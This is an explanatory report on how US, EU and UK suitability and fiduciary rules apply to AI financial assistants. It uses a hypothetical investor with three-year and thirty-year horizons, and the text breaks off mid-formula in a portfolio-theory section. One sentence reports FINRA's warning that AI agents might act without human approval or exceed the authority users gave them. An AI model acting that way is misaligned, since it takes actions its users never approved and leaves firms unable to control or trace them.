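# Suitability obligations for language model financial assistants and client time horizons

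## What suitability and fiduciary rules require

Suitability rules require investment recommendations to fit the client's circumstances, aims and attitude to risk. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, these rules bind most firms that recommend investments to the public. American investment advisers also owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to serve the client's best interest with care and loyalty, and includes giving suitable advice.

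Lawmakers wrote these rules for human brokers and advisers, who meet a client, ask questions and recommend something. Software has since taken over some of that work. A robo-adviser is a regulated service that uses fixed rules to turn an online questionnaire into a managed portfolio, so two clients who give the same answers get the same portfolio. A language model assistant, or assistant, is a product built on a large language model, a program that has learned to write text from a very large body of existing text. It answers a person's questions about money in conversation. There is no form to fill in, so the assistant bases its answer on whatever the conversation contains. The person may give their age but forget their debts, or mention a house purchase only in passing. Some assistants fall outside the rules because of who runs them or how general their answers are. A firm covered by the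 rules must give its clients suitable advice whether a person or a program writes it.

### Time horizon, risk tolerance and risk capacity

A client's time horizon is how long the client expects to keep money invested before needing it for a particular goal. Each goal has its own horizon, so one client can have several, such as a few months for an emergency fund, five years for a car, and decades for a pension. A client's age is therefore a weak proxy for these horizons.

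Risk tolerance is how much risk the client is willing to take. Risk capacity is how much loss the client's finances, obligations and time horizon allow. A retiree who lives off his savings and enjoys taking risks has high tolerance but low capacity. British rules refer to capacity as a client's "ability to bear losses", while American rules mostly treat it as part of the client's financial situation.

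An adviser who makes a personal recommendation must first collect and then use a client profile, which consists of these facts and others such as income, debts and investment experience. A personal recommendation is advice to take a particular investment step, presented as suitable for a person or based on that person's circumstances. For example, an adviser makes one by telling someone to move their savings into a named share fund because they are young and have a steady job. A statement that shares have earned more than cash over most long periods is general information.

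### One client in two versions

Maya is 34 and has $60,000 to invest, a steady job and moderate risk tolerance. In version A she needs the money for a house deposit in three years, and in version B she needs it for retirement in thirty years. The two versions are otherwise identical.

Suppose Maya puts the whole sum into a fund of company shares, and three years later it has fallen 30 per cent, leaving her with $42,000. In version A the seller wants the deposit now, so she has to buy a smaller house, borrow more or wait. In version B she has twenty-seven years left. The fund may recover in that time, though it isn't guaranteed to, and she can keep adding to it from her salary. Economists disagree about how much extra risk a long horizon justifies, but the loss affects Maya sooner in version A, and she has fewer ways to make up for it.

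Maya is equally willing to take risk in both versions, but her capacity for risk differs because it depends partly on her time horizon. An adviser who considered only her risk tolerance, or only her age, would give her the same portfolio in both versions.

### Brokers in the United States

American law distinguishes brokers, who carry out and often recommend trades for customers, from investment advisers, who are in the business of giving advice. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees both. Brokers also answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that writes rules for its member firms and the people who work for them.

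The classic statement of suitability is FINRA's *2111. Suitability*. Under this rule, a member firm or its representative "must have a reasonable basis to believe" that a recommended transaction or strategy suits the customer, based on what reasonable diligence has revealed about the customer's investment profile. The profile includes the customer's age, finances, tax position, existing investments, investment experience, investment objectives, "investment time horizon", risk tolerance, liquidity needs (the need to turn investments back into cash quickly), and anything else the customer discloses. As FINRA explained in 2012, when the rule was new, the previous rule did not name time horizon, age, investment experience, liquidity needs or risk tolerance.

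Rule 2111 contains three duties. *Reasonable-basis suitability* requires the broker to understand a product's risks and rewards well enough to believe that it suits at least some investors. A broker who recommends a product without that understanding breaks the rule even if the product happens to suit the customer. *Customer-specific suitability* requires the product to match the particular customer's profile, so the difference between the two Mayas matters here. *Quantitative suitability* concerns a series of trades that may be excessive together even if each looks fine alone. Signs of excess include a high turnover rate, high costs relative to the money in the account, and rapid buying and selling. In the 2012 version of the rule, this duty covered only brokers who controlled the customer's account, but the current version has no such limit. If a client consults an assistant every week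 and it suggests a small, plausible change each time, the assistant could breach this duty even if no single suggestion is bad.

FINRA requires firms to use reasonable diligence "to obtain and analyze" all the factors listed in the customer's profile. A firm may omit a factor only if it has a reasonable basis, documented with specificity, for believing that the factor is irrelevant to the case. It may weight the factors differently depending on the facts of the case. A separate provision forbids a recommendation unless the broker reasonably believes that the customer has the financial ability to meet the commitment, a test close to risk capacity. Another bars firms from disclaiming any of these responsibilities, including in small print under a recommendation.

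Rule 2111 matters little in Maya's case, though, because since June 2020 it has not applied to recommendations that fall under Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule for brokers who deal with retail customers. The eCFR's *Regulation best interest* defines a retail customer as a natural person, or that person's legal representative, who receives a broker's recommendation and uses it mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Maya fits this definition in both versions. Rule 2111 still governs recommendations to customers outside the definition, such as companies, and it relaxes the customer-specific duty for institutions that can judge risks independently and confirm that they do.

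Regulation Best Interest requires the broker to act in the retail customer's best interest "at the time the recommendation is made", without putting the broker's own interest ahead. A broker meets that standard by meeting four narrower obligations:

- *Disclosure.* The broker tells the customer in writing about fees, the limits of the service and conflicts of interest.
- *Care.* The broker uses reasonable diligence, care and skill in making the recommendation.
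- *Conflict of interest.* The firm keeps written policies to identify conflicts and to disclose, reduce or remove them. Sales contests and quotas tied to particular securities over a limited period have to go.
- *Compliance.* The firm keeps and enforces written policies to achieve compliance with the regulation as a whole.

The care obligation closely follows Rule 2111. The broker needs a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation could serve at least some retail customers, that it serves this particular customer, and that a series of recommendations is not excessive. The customer profile lists the same items, including the "investment time horizon". The standard changes from "suitable" to "in the best interest", and the eCFR text requires the broker to understand and weigh cost along with risk and reward.

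The effect of a fund's charges also depends on the client's time horizon. A one-off sales charge of 3 per cent on Maya's $60,000 takes $1,800, which is $600 a year over the three years of version A and $60 a year over the thirty years of version B. An annual fee of 1 per cent of the balance takes a larger share the longer she invests, removing about 3 per cent of what she would otherwise have after three years and about 26 per cent after thirty. A broker who weighs cost properly could therefore prefer different charging structures for the two Mayas, even for funds that hold the same shares.

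### Investment advisers and the fiduciary duty

In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 governs investment advisers, generally including robo-advisers that manage clients' portfolios. The Act does not define advisers' fiduciary duty, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1963. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) sets out the agency's reading of the duty. It covers advisers registered with the SEC or a state, as well as those not required or not allowed to register. The duty is enforced through the Act's antifraud section, part of which requires only negligence, so a firm that gives advice through software can be liable without intending to deceive.

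The fiduciary duty consists of loyalty and care. Loyalty requires the adviser not to put its own interest ahead of the client's, and to either eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Care includes giving advice in the client's best interest, which the SEC takes to include suitable advice. It also includes seeking good execution of trades when the adviser picks the broker, and monitoring over the course of the relationship.

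The adviser starts with a reasonable inquiry into the client's objectives. For a retail client, this covers at least the financial situation, financial sophistication, investment experience and financial goals. The adviser must also investigate the investment well enough to avoid relying on materially wrong or incomplete information. The adviser uses both to form a reasonable belief that the advice serves this client, which includes considering whether the investment goes only to clients who "can and are willing to tolerate the risks". The phrase covers both capacity ("can") and tolerance ("are willing").

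The minimum list for a retail client covers time horizon only through financial goals, such as saving for a house deposit in three years. The SEC lists "time horizon" among the things to weigh about a product or strategy, along with liquidity, volatility and cost of exit, so an adviser has to compare the product's horizon with the client's goal. The SEC's example is the less familiar mismatch, in which the product's horizon is too short for the client. Some exchange-traded funds use borrowing or derivatives to multiply or reverse an index's movements, and their designers meant them mainly as short-term trading tools for sophisticated investors. Such a fund may not serve a retail client who has no specific short-term trading purpose, such as someone saving for retirement in thirty years. Where it does serve a client, the adviser has to monitor it daily.

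The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on care obligations is clearer, because the profile it describes for both brokers and advisers generally includes the client's "investment time horizon". Although a staff bulletin gives the views of the agency's staff and creates no new law, an adviser would be unwise to argue that the horizon was optional.

Brokers and advisers differ most in how long their duty lasts. Regulation Best Interest applies when a broker makes a recommendation. An adviser in a continuing relationship must generally keep the client's profile up to date and adjust the advice. The SEC lists retirement, a change in marital status and a change in tax law as events that could call for a new inquiry. One-time advice with no continuing relationship needs no updating. Suppose the Maya of version B mentions in her fifth year that she now wants to buy a house in two years. An adviser with an ongoing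 mandate has to act on this because the basis of her portfolio is out of date. A broker who made a single recommendation five years earlier has no new duty under the regulation until the next recommendation.

### The European Union

The EU's main law on investment services is the directive MiFID II. Its suitability rule, Article 25(2), binds investment firms that give investment advice or manage portfolios, and doesn't distinguish between brokers and advisers as US rules do. Before recommending anything, the firm must find out about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including the ability to bear losses) and investment objectives (including risk tolerance). It may then recommend only what suits the client on all three. The main article therefore treats risk tolerance and the ability to bear losses as separate tests.

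Delegated Regulation 2017/565 adds detail to the directive and applies directly in every member state. Under Article 54, the client's objectives include, where relevant, how long the client wants to hold the investment, the purpose of investing and the client's risk preferences. EU firms must also ask about sustainability preferences, which the American profile lists do not include. The same article requires firms to give retail clients a report explaining why the advice is suitable, with reference to the investment term. It also provides that a firm advising through an automated or semi-automated system remains fully responsible for the suitability assessment.

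The Retail Investment Strategy, a large reform that the European Commission proposed in 2023, came close to changing this. It consists of a directive that would amend MiFID II and several other laws, plus a separate regulation on the information sheets that accompany investment products. In June 2026, Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy* (2026) described the package as final and listed changes to suitability assessments. One was a lighter test for advisers who recommended diversified, non-complex and cost-efficient products. According to Citi's *Global Trustee and Fiduciary Services Bite-Sized Issue 1* (2026), these advisers would no longer have had to assess the client's investment knowledge. That relief does not concern when the client needs the money.

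On 12 November 2026, the European Parliament rejected the directive by 300 votes to 286. Approval had looked like a formality, according to the dpa news agency's report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kapitalmärkte*. Some members objected that the package added bureaucracy for advisers without protecting investors better. The regulation on information sheets did pass, as confirmed by *Making investors out of Europeans* (2026), published by Renew Europe, the political group of the package's lead negotiator. The directive could still pass, since the Council of member states has yet to vote and negotiators could rework the text. For now, the strategy has not changed Article 25(2) or Article 54.

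### The United Kingdom

British rules come from the EU ones and still resemble them closely. *COBS 9A Suitability (MiFID and insurance-based investment products provisions)* is a chapter of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) handbook, and a note to its core rule traces that rule to Article 25(2). The chapter applies to firms that give investment advice or manage portfolios, with an exception for targeted support, a newer and more limited service. These firms must obtain the necessary information about a client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and objectives, and must recommend only what is suitable, "in particular, in accordance with the client's risk tolerance and ability to bear losses".

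The information about objectives must include, where relevant, "the length of time for which they wish to hold the investment". After advising a retail client, a British firm must also provide a suitability report. The report explains how the recommendation meets the client's objectives and circumstances, with reference to "the investment term required", the client's knowledge and experience, and the client's attitude to risk and capacity for loss. The client ordinarily receives it before the transaction goes through. Neither Rule 2111 nor Regulation Best Interest requires such a report.

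The chapter also bars a firm from recommending anything if it has not obtained the required information or has nothing suitable to offer. If Maya asks which fund to buy and the firm doesn't know when she needs the money, it must ask her or decline to recommend one. A firm may rely on what clients tell it unless it knows, or ought to know, that the information is manifestly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure the information is reliable, and its questions and profiling tools must be fit for purpose.

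Under the text, a firm that leaves all or some of its advising to software "remains responsible for the suitability assessment", and the FCA adds that using an electronic system does not affect that obligation. The rule does not distinguish between a questionnaire with fixed scoring and a language model that composes each answer, so a firm cannot defend unsuitable advice by pointing out that no employee wrote it. The two American brokerage rules have no equivalent sentence, but they do not seem to need one, because their duties fall on whichever firm or person makes the recommendation and neither exempts advice drafted by a machine.

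### What a firm would have to establish about Maya

The table lists the main points a firm under each regime would have to settle before recommending a portfolio to Maya through an assistant.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Version A: deposit in three years | Version B: retirement in thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 2111 | Brokers, where Regulation Best Interest does not apply | Does the product suit a three-year horizon and a need for cash at the end of it? | Does it suit a thirty-year goal, and is the amount of trading along the way justified? |
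| Regulation Best Interest | Brokers advising retail customers | Is this in her best interest today, given the deposit date and the costs of getting in and out? | Is it in her best interest today, given three decades of annual fees? |
| Advisers Act fiduciary duty | Investment advisers, including most robo-advisers | Can she tolerate a loss just before she buys, as well as being willing to? | Can and will she tolerate large falls along the way, and when should the adviser check her circumstances again? |
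| MiFID II, Articles 25(2) and 54 | EU investment firms that advise or manage portfolios | Is she able to bear a loss on money she has already earmarked? | Does the portfolio meet her retirement objective within her risk tolerance? |
| COBS 9A | UK firms that advise or manage portfolios | Can the firm explain in writing how the advice fits a three-year term and her capacity for loss? | Can it explain how the advice fits a thirty-year term, and whether she will need periodic reviews? |

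Putting all $60,000 into shares in version A would be hard to defend in any row. Maya's moderate risk tolerance counts against it, and the deposit date rules it out. The rules do not treat the most cautious product as automatically suitable. In version B, an adviser who left the money in a savings account for thirty years would stay well within her risk tolerance but could still fail her, because the recommendation must also meet her investment objectives, and inflation alone might prevent that.

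Both versions omit several facts. Maya may have other savings, expensive debts or a generous workplace pension. Her deposit date may be fixed by contract, or it may be a target that could slip by two years. Any of these could change her capacity for loss, and a firm under any of the five regimes would need to know at least some of them before recommending anything.

### Judging the basis of the advice

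The rules require an adviser to have a reasonable basis for a recommendation when making it, whatever the market does afterwards. Suppose an adviser inquires properly and puts 80 per cent of version B's money into shares, which lose a third of their value the following year. Maya's $60,000 becomes $44,000 if the rest holds steady, but that loss alone does not make the advice unsuitable. An adviser who puts version A's deposit into shares without asking when Maya needs the money has broken the rules, even if the shares go up.

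Regulation Best Interest expressly applies its standard at the time the recommendation is made. Rule 2111 and the British chapter require the firm to have a "reasonable basis" for what it recommends, so good faith alone is not enough. The SEC adds that an adviser who made a reasonable inquiry should not be held responsible for advice that turns out wrong because the client misled the adviser about the facts. The FCA requires firms to record the date and time of the advice, the instrument they recommended and the suitability report, so that someone can later reconstruct what the firm knew and why it thought the advice was suitable. An adviser with a continuing duty must meet the test again at each portfolio review and whenever the adviser learns something that should prompt one.

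Because the test concerns the basis for a recommendation, more than one recommendation can pass it. The suitable range is the set of portfolios that a competent adviser could reasonably recommend to a given client. For version A, it might include an insured savings account, short-dated government bonds, or a mixture. For version B, one adviser might put 60 per cent into shares and another 80, and both could give sound reasons. In *One Size Fits None*, a study of language models as investment advisers, Ross and Lo (2026) argue more generally that reasonable advisers will disagree about the exact allocation, because the best portfolio depends on contested assumptions about returns, correlations and the client's aversion to risk. The SEC also lets an adviser recommend a more expensive product if its other features make it better for the client.

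Ross and Lo also conclude, more strictly, that a recommendation that reduces the whole profile to a single dominant input is "unsuitable by the legal standard that governs financial advice". This goes somewhat further than the rules do. FINRA lets the weight of each factor vary with the case, and for the Maya of version A the three-year deadline could properly decide almost everything. A method that lets the same factor dominate for every client is harder to defend. If a firm's assistant gives the time horizon almost no weight whether the money is due in three years or in thirty, the firm will struggle to argue that it analysed the horizon at all.

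## When an AI assistant counts as an adviser

Suitability and fiduciary duties apply to people and firms that advise on or recommend investments as a business. A language model is neither a person nor a firm, so whether these duties apply depends on who offers the assistant, to whom, and what it tells the user. Suppose an assistant tells Maya to move her $60,000 into a particular bond fund. This could happen under three arrangements.

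She might be using a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. Its maker does not present itself as her adviser, and the usual view is that nobody owes her a duty to check that the fund suits her, though some lawyers dispute this.

Her broker or investment adviser might instead offer the assistant to its clients. The firm then owes her the duty, even if it rents the model from a technology company. The FCA holds firms responsible for AI services that third parties supply, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

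Maya might instead have a human adviser who uses a model to summarise meetings and draft recommendations. The adviser and the adviser's firm owe her the duty. The software company deals with the firm and generally has no advisory relationship with Maya, who may not know the tool exists. An adviser who forwards a draft recommendation without reading it would struggle to show a reasonable basis for it.

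Deciding whether there is any duty in the chatbot's case is harder than deciding how a firm meets its duty in the last two arrangements.

### Who is an investment adviser in the United States

Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an investment adviser is any person who "for compensation, engages in the business of advising others" about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. "Person" includes companies. In a 1987 release the SEC divided the definition into three elements:

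- *Advice about securities.* The advice need not name a particular share or fund. Comparing securities in general with other investments can be enough. Help with a household budget usually falls outside, and the Act excludes anyone who advises only on US government securities.
- *Being in the business.* Advising need not be the person's main activity. Someone who gives specific investment advice more than rarely is likely to meet this element, as is anyone who claims to be an adviser.
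- *Compensation.* Any economic benefit counts, including a fee that covers other services as well. The client need not pay separately for the advice.

None of the elements requires a human to write the advice. The SEC lets firms that advise through an interactive website register with it, and it tightened the conditions for doing so in 2024.

The Act also excludes lawyers, accountants, engineers and teachers whose investment advice is solely incidental to their profession. Brokers are excluded if their advice is solely incidental to their brokerage and they receive no special compensation for it. Software companies have no exclusion of their own, but they might qualify for the one covering publishers of a "bona fide" newspaper, magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation".

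The Supreme Court interpreted that exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory firm until the SEC revoked its registration, after he was convicted of offences including misappropriating a client's money. He kept selling newsletters that commented on the markets and recommended particular securities, and the SEC sued unsuccessfully to stop him. The majority concluded that Congress had meant to regulate personal advisory relationships, and that Lowe's newsletters were impersonal because every subscriber received the same text, whatever their circumstances. The newsletters were also bona fide, because they contained disinterested commentary rather than paid promotion, and they were not timed to particular market events. Three other justices agreed with the result but would have based it on the First Amendment.

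A chatbot's answer fits the publisher's exclusion poorly when it draws on the user's own facts. Such an answer goes to one person, when that person asks, and depends on what they have disclosed, so it resembles the personal advice that the Court distinguished from Lowe's newsletters. An answer to "What is an index fund?" is much closer to a magazine article. The same chatbot may give both kinds of answer within a minute, and *Lowe* provides no rule for a service that does this.

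The First Amendment might still limit what the government can require. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), a federal appeals court considered software that told currency traders when to buy and sell. Its sellers had told customers to follow the signals mechanically. The court held that the First Amendment did not shield the sellers from a registration requirement, because the signals triggered action without appealing to the customer's judgement. The case arose under commodities law, but the distinction could matter here. A chatbot that sets out Maya's options and leaves her to choose has a better claim to protection than one that gives her orders.

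### When a broker makes a recommendation

Under the broker rules, a broker is someone who carries out trades for others, so a chatbot that cannot trade is unlikely to be one. When a broker offers an assistant, the broker's obligations for a given message depend on whether it amounts to a recommendation.

Neither Rule 2111 nor Regulation Best Interest defines "recommendation". The SEC and FINRA look at all the circumstances, especially whether a customer could reasonably see a message as a call to action that would influence them to trade a particular security or group of securities. The more closely a firm tailors a message to one customer, the more likely the message is to be a recommendation.

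In a 2001 notice, FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, gave examples of online services that resemble what AI assistants now do. A search tool that lets customers filter securities by objective criteria does not ordinarily make recommendations. A tool makes a recommendation if it takes a customer's goal, age, finances and risk tolerance and displays specific securities the customer could buy or sell to reach that goal. A firm also makes a recommendation if it analyses a customer's financial or online activity and sends investment suggestions based on it, even if the customer did not request them.

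Under Rule 2111, a broker can explain diversification, compare the past returns of shares and bonds, or estimate future retirement income without triggering the suitability duty, as long as it does not recommend a particular security. It can also offer general asset allocation models under certain conditions. A broker's assistant could therefore tell Maya that people often keep money for a near-term purchase out of shares. If it also names a fund, the firm probably needs her client profile.

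### ChatGPT and a user's linked accounts

In May 2026 OpenAI released a feature that brings a general-purpose chatbot much closer to meeting these tests. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a preview for American Pro subscribers, and the company extended the preview to the cheaper Plus plan on 25 June. Users can connect accounts from more than 12,000 financial institutions through Plaid, a company that links apps to banks. ChatGPT can then read their balances, transactions, investments and liabilities, but it cannot see full account numbers or change anything in the accounts.

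Users can also tell ChatGPT about goals and obligations, such as a car they plan to buy next year or a loan from their parents, and it can store these as "financial memories" for later conversations. OpenAI says a helpful answer has to reflect a person's income, spending, balances, debts, goals and timing. That covers most of the client profile that Rule 2111 requires of a broker, with the notable exception of risk tolerance.

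OpenAI tells users that the feature "is not a replacement for professional financial advice". The announcement does not mention any registration by OpenAI or a partner as an investment adviser or broker. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is involved. These statements show what role OpenAI wants the product to have, but they do not determine its legal status, because the Advisers Act defines an adviser by what it does and is paid for.

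The announcement's worked example falls well outside the definition because the plan, though highly personal, contains no advice about securities. A user on a $110,000 salary asks how to save more over the next few months. ChatGPT reviews the user's recent spending and proposes limits of $450 a month on dining and $300 on shopping, with an automatic transfer of $500 a month to savings.

Suppose Maya links the account that holds her $60,000, all of it in a share fund, tells ChatGPT that she needs a house deposit in three years, and asks whether she should change anything. A reply explaining why shares are risky for money she needs soon is still close to education. But if it tells her to sell the share fund and buy a named bond fund, it is advice about particular securities, based on her own accounts and goal. OpenAI would find it hard to invoke the publisher's exclusion for that advice, particularly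 since it promotes the feature as making guidance "more personal and complete".

The other two elements are more open to argument. Maya pays for her subscription, and since an adviser need not charge separately for advice, the fee could count as compensation. OpenAI could reply that she pays for a general tool whose uses mostly don't involve securities, and that it is no more in the advisory business than a company that sells spreadsheets. That reply is weaker for a dedicated finance feature with a portfolio dashboard than for the ordinary chatbot. OpenAI reports that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgeting, investments and other financial matters, so it would be hard to call investment answers rare.

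On these facts OpenAI does not look like a broker, because ChatGPT has read-only access and cannot place a trade. Whether it is an investment adviser depends on how often the product gives specific advice and whether the subscription pays for that advice. Once a user links an account, OpenAI can no longer claim in its defence that it knew nothing about that user, though linking does not settle either of those questions.

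### What the SEC and FINRA have said about AI advice

Both American regulators have so far applied their existing rules to AI instead of writing separate ones. In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule requiring brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in the predictive technology they use with investors, a category broad enough to include language models. The industry objected to that breadth, and the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, leaving the ordinary duties of loyalty and care in place.

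The SEC's examiners check how firms meet those duties. Their priorities for fiscal year 2026 included whether automated tools produce advice consistent with investors' profiles and whether firms describe their use of AI accurately. The SEC examines only the firms it oversees, which excludes chatbot makers that have not registered, even if many people take their chatbots' advice.

FINRA told its members in a June 2024 notice that its rules apply to generative AI as they would to any other tool, whether a firm builds the model or buys it. In its December 2025 oversight report, FINRA warned that AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps on a user's behalf) might act without human approval, exceed the authority the user meant to give, or take steps that are hard to trace.

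A broker whose AI agent trades for customers may also be regulated as an adviser. Under a 2019 SEC interpretation, a broker with unlimited discretion over a customer's account is giving more than incidental advice, so it loses the broker exclusion and must comply with the Advisers Act. If Maya's broker offered an agent that could choose and buy investments for her without asking, the firm would probably owe her a fiduciary duty as well as the duties of Regulation Best Interest.

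### The British boundary

The FCA calls the limit of its authority the *perimeter*. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) explains that a business needs authorisation if it carries on a specified activity, in relation to a specified investment, by way of business. This applies whatever technology the business uses. Operating without authorisation is a criminal offence.

For most firms that are already authorised, advising means making a personal recommendation, which can be to buy, sell or keep an investment. The firm must address the recommendation to someone as an investor, so one issued only to the public does not count. An assistant makes a personal recommendation if it tells a client "Sell your share fund and buy this bond fund, since you need the money in three years", but not if it only says "Shares are risky over three years".

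Since 2018, British law has applied a narrower definition of regulated advice to authorised firms, covering only personal recommendations. Anyone else can give regulated advice by advising an investor on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, even if the advice is not personal. The law exempts periodicals and information services whose main purpose is not to give such advice. An unauthorised chatbot maker therefore has less room than a bank to comment on named funds, unless this or another exemption applies.

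A third service, called *targeted support*, now sits between general guidance and full advice. It took effect in April 2026 and allows regulated firms to suggest an investment or pension decision to a group of consumers with common characteristics. For example, a firm might suggest a diversified fund to people who hold a large amount of cash and don't expect to need it for ten years. Maya could belong to that group if she is saving for retirement but not if she is saving for a deposit, so the firm would still have to ask about her time horizon before placing her in it. The suggestion would be based on the group's characteristics and would not be a personal plan for her.

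Mills notes that only about 9 per cent of British consumers receive traditional regulated advice. Targeted support is meant for the many people who don't pay for advice. Firms complain that a general chatbot can give them a far more individual answer than targeted support permits, without any of the obligations.

### The Mills Review

Sheldon Mills, then an executive director of the FCA, wrote the review for the regulator's board, which published it on 6 July 2026. It places uses of AI on a scale according to the person's role. An *operator* uses AI as a tool, and a *collaborator* plans and acts with it. The review confusingly calls the next level *consultant*, although the person at this level is the client, who chooses among the AI's recommendations. An *approver* authorises actions the AI has prepared, and an *observer* watches it act within agreed limits.

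Mills found that most of the British framework still works, particularly where people make the decisions. The regulatory perimeter comes under strain sooner, because general chatbots can shape a decision without clearly carrying on a regulated activity. People who rely on them lose the protections that come with regulated advice. The problem may grow if a chatbot maker begins to accept referral fees or paid placement, since it may then do much the same work as a regulated intermediary before anyone has decided whether the rules apply.

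The review's first recommendation was that the FCA consider a study of general-purpose models outside the perimeter. The study would be carried out within three to six months, between early October 2026 and early January 2027, and would examine how people use chatbots for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt. Lawyers would examine how the line between advice and guidance works in conversation, and when a general tool acts "by way of business". The FCA could then amend its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or change nothing. Mills also suggested that the FCA might later revisit targeted support to let regulated firms use AI to give more individual help. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the FCA is not bound to act on any of this.

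### Do general chatbots already cross the line?

In its perimeter report of March 2026, the FCA wrote that people who consult general-purpose models "aren't receiving regulated advice", because these tools are not set up to help with financial decisions. A model deployed specifically to give financial advice probably does fall inside the regulatory perimeter.

Gareth Fatchett, writing in Professional Adviser, thinks the first half of that position needs more scrutiny. To test it, he asked several widely available models for specific financial advice, though he accepts that there are "genuine legal complications" (*Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, 2026). Members of the House of Lords have also challenged the FCA over whether it should regulate platforms such as ChatGPT (Hughes, *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*, 2026).

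The case for a breach rests on the legal definitions, which concern the content of a communication and whether someone gives it by way of business. They contain no exemption for general-purpose products. If Maya tells a chatbot that she needs her deposit in three years and it answers that a named bond fund would suit her, it has made a personal recommendation in the legal sense. The FCA would have grounds to investigate a person who did this regularly for a monthly fee. On this argument, the FCA is wrong to rely on the tool's purpose rather than its output.

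The maker of an AI assistant has reasonable arguments that it isn't giving regulated investment advice. It is unclear whether a maker is in the business of advising on investments when it sells access to a general model and the user chooses the subject. Further exemptions may apply if the maker is based abroad, and many of the assistant's answers will be too general to name an investment. None of these arguments helps much when the maker designs and markets the product for personal finance. Under the FCA's own distinction, OpenAI would probably find them much harder to make if it brought something like ChatGPT's finance feature to Britain, since it set up the feature to help with personal finance decisions.

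### Why the FCA is not asking for a new law

The FCA responded in October 2026. In a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, Rusu (2026), asked the makers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial answers. EconoTimes reported that the regulator was taking six of the seven Mills recommendations into its existing work and had set no deadline for the disclaimers. Rusu also acknowledged that the line between regulated and unregulated AI advice is blurring, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026).

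Three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, ruled out campaigning for legislation. Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) quotes the defence that this is "the appropriate proportionate response". The FCA has argued elsewhere that existing frameworks already reduce many of the risks of AI, and that relying on them is the best way to support growth while the technology changes quickly. Government and Parliament decide where the regulatory perimeter lies, so the FCA has concentrated on making sure consumers know what it covers.

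The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports a July 2026 survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned or were considering investments. Of these, 44 per cent wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and about a third expected compensation if AI advice went wrong. They would normally have no claim on the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against firms, or on the scheme that compensates customers of failed firms. In a larger survey for the FCA, only 40 per cent of consumers knew that they would have no formal route to redress after following a general chatbot's advice.

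Disclaimers are easy to add and could correct those beliefs, but they may do less to reduce reliance on AI. In the July survey, 73 per cent of respondents knew that AI can give inaccurate information, yet 38 per cent thought it fine to make an investment decision based on AI output alone. Disclaimers also don't change the advice itself. A chatbot that never asks Maya when she needs her money will still lack that date after telling her the limits of its role.

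### The European Union

EU law uses the same personal recommendation test, and under its rules advice delivered over the internet can meet that test. Under 2010 guidance from the predecessor of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, a firm that tells a client a product would suit their needs is probably still giving advice even if it adds a disclaimer saying otherwise.

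In May 2024, ESMA issued a statement on AI to firms that serve retail investors. These firms must act in the client's best interest whichever tools they use, and their management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI systems make them. The statement also covers staff who use public chatbots without their employer's approval. If an adviser at a European firm pastes Maya's details into ChatGPT and passes on the answer, the advice is therefore still subject to the rules.

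In March 2025, ESMA and the national regulators warned people who consult chatbots on their own that publicly available AI tools may use outdated or false information, that most are not authorised to give investment advice, and that the tools may have no obligation to act in the user's best interest.

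## How a client's time horizon should change a portfolio

The suitability rules require a firm to find out when a client needs the money, but they don't specify how the firm should use the answer. In practice, advisers put more into shares when the horizon is longer. Target-date funds move from shares towards bonds as a chosen retirement year approaches, and Morningstar's *How time horizon affects the odds of equity investing* notes that every such fund for people retiring in 2050 holds more shares than any for people retiring in 2025. Choi, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Practical Finance*, describe a common rule of thumb, which is to keep any money you might spend soon in cash and put a percentage of the rest equal to 100 minus your age into shares. At 34, Maya would put 66 per cent of her long-term money into shares.

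The usual argument for giving clients with longer horizons more shares fails under the standard assumptions of finance theory. That argument, known as time diversification, is that shares are risky over one year but safe over thirty because good and bad years cancel out. Better arguments for considering the horizon depend on facts about the client that can't be inferred from the horizon alone.

### The Samuelson and Merton result

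Merton (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, considered an investor who divides her wealth between shares and a safe asset and can change the split at any time. The best proportion to hold in shares is

(μ − r) / (γσ²)

Here μ is the expected yearly return on shares, r is the safe return, σ is the volatility of shares (the standard deviation of their yearly returns), and γ measures the investor's aversion to risk. Someone with a γ of 3 would accept an even chance of losing 10 per cent of her wealth only if she could otherwise gain at least 14 per cent.

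If shares return 4 percentage points more than the safe asset with a volatility of 16 per cent, and a γ of 3 represents Maya's moderate risk tolerance, the best proportion to hold in shares is 0.04 / (3 × 0.16²), or 52 per cent. The formula does not include the time horizon, so the result is the same whether Maya invests for three years or thirty.

A derivation in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) shows where the horizon goes. For an investor who cares about her wealth at the end of T years, maximising expected utility comes down to maximising

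[r + (μ − r)θ − ½γσ²θ²] × T

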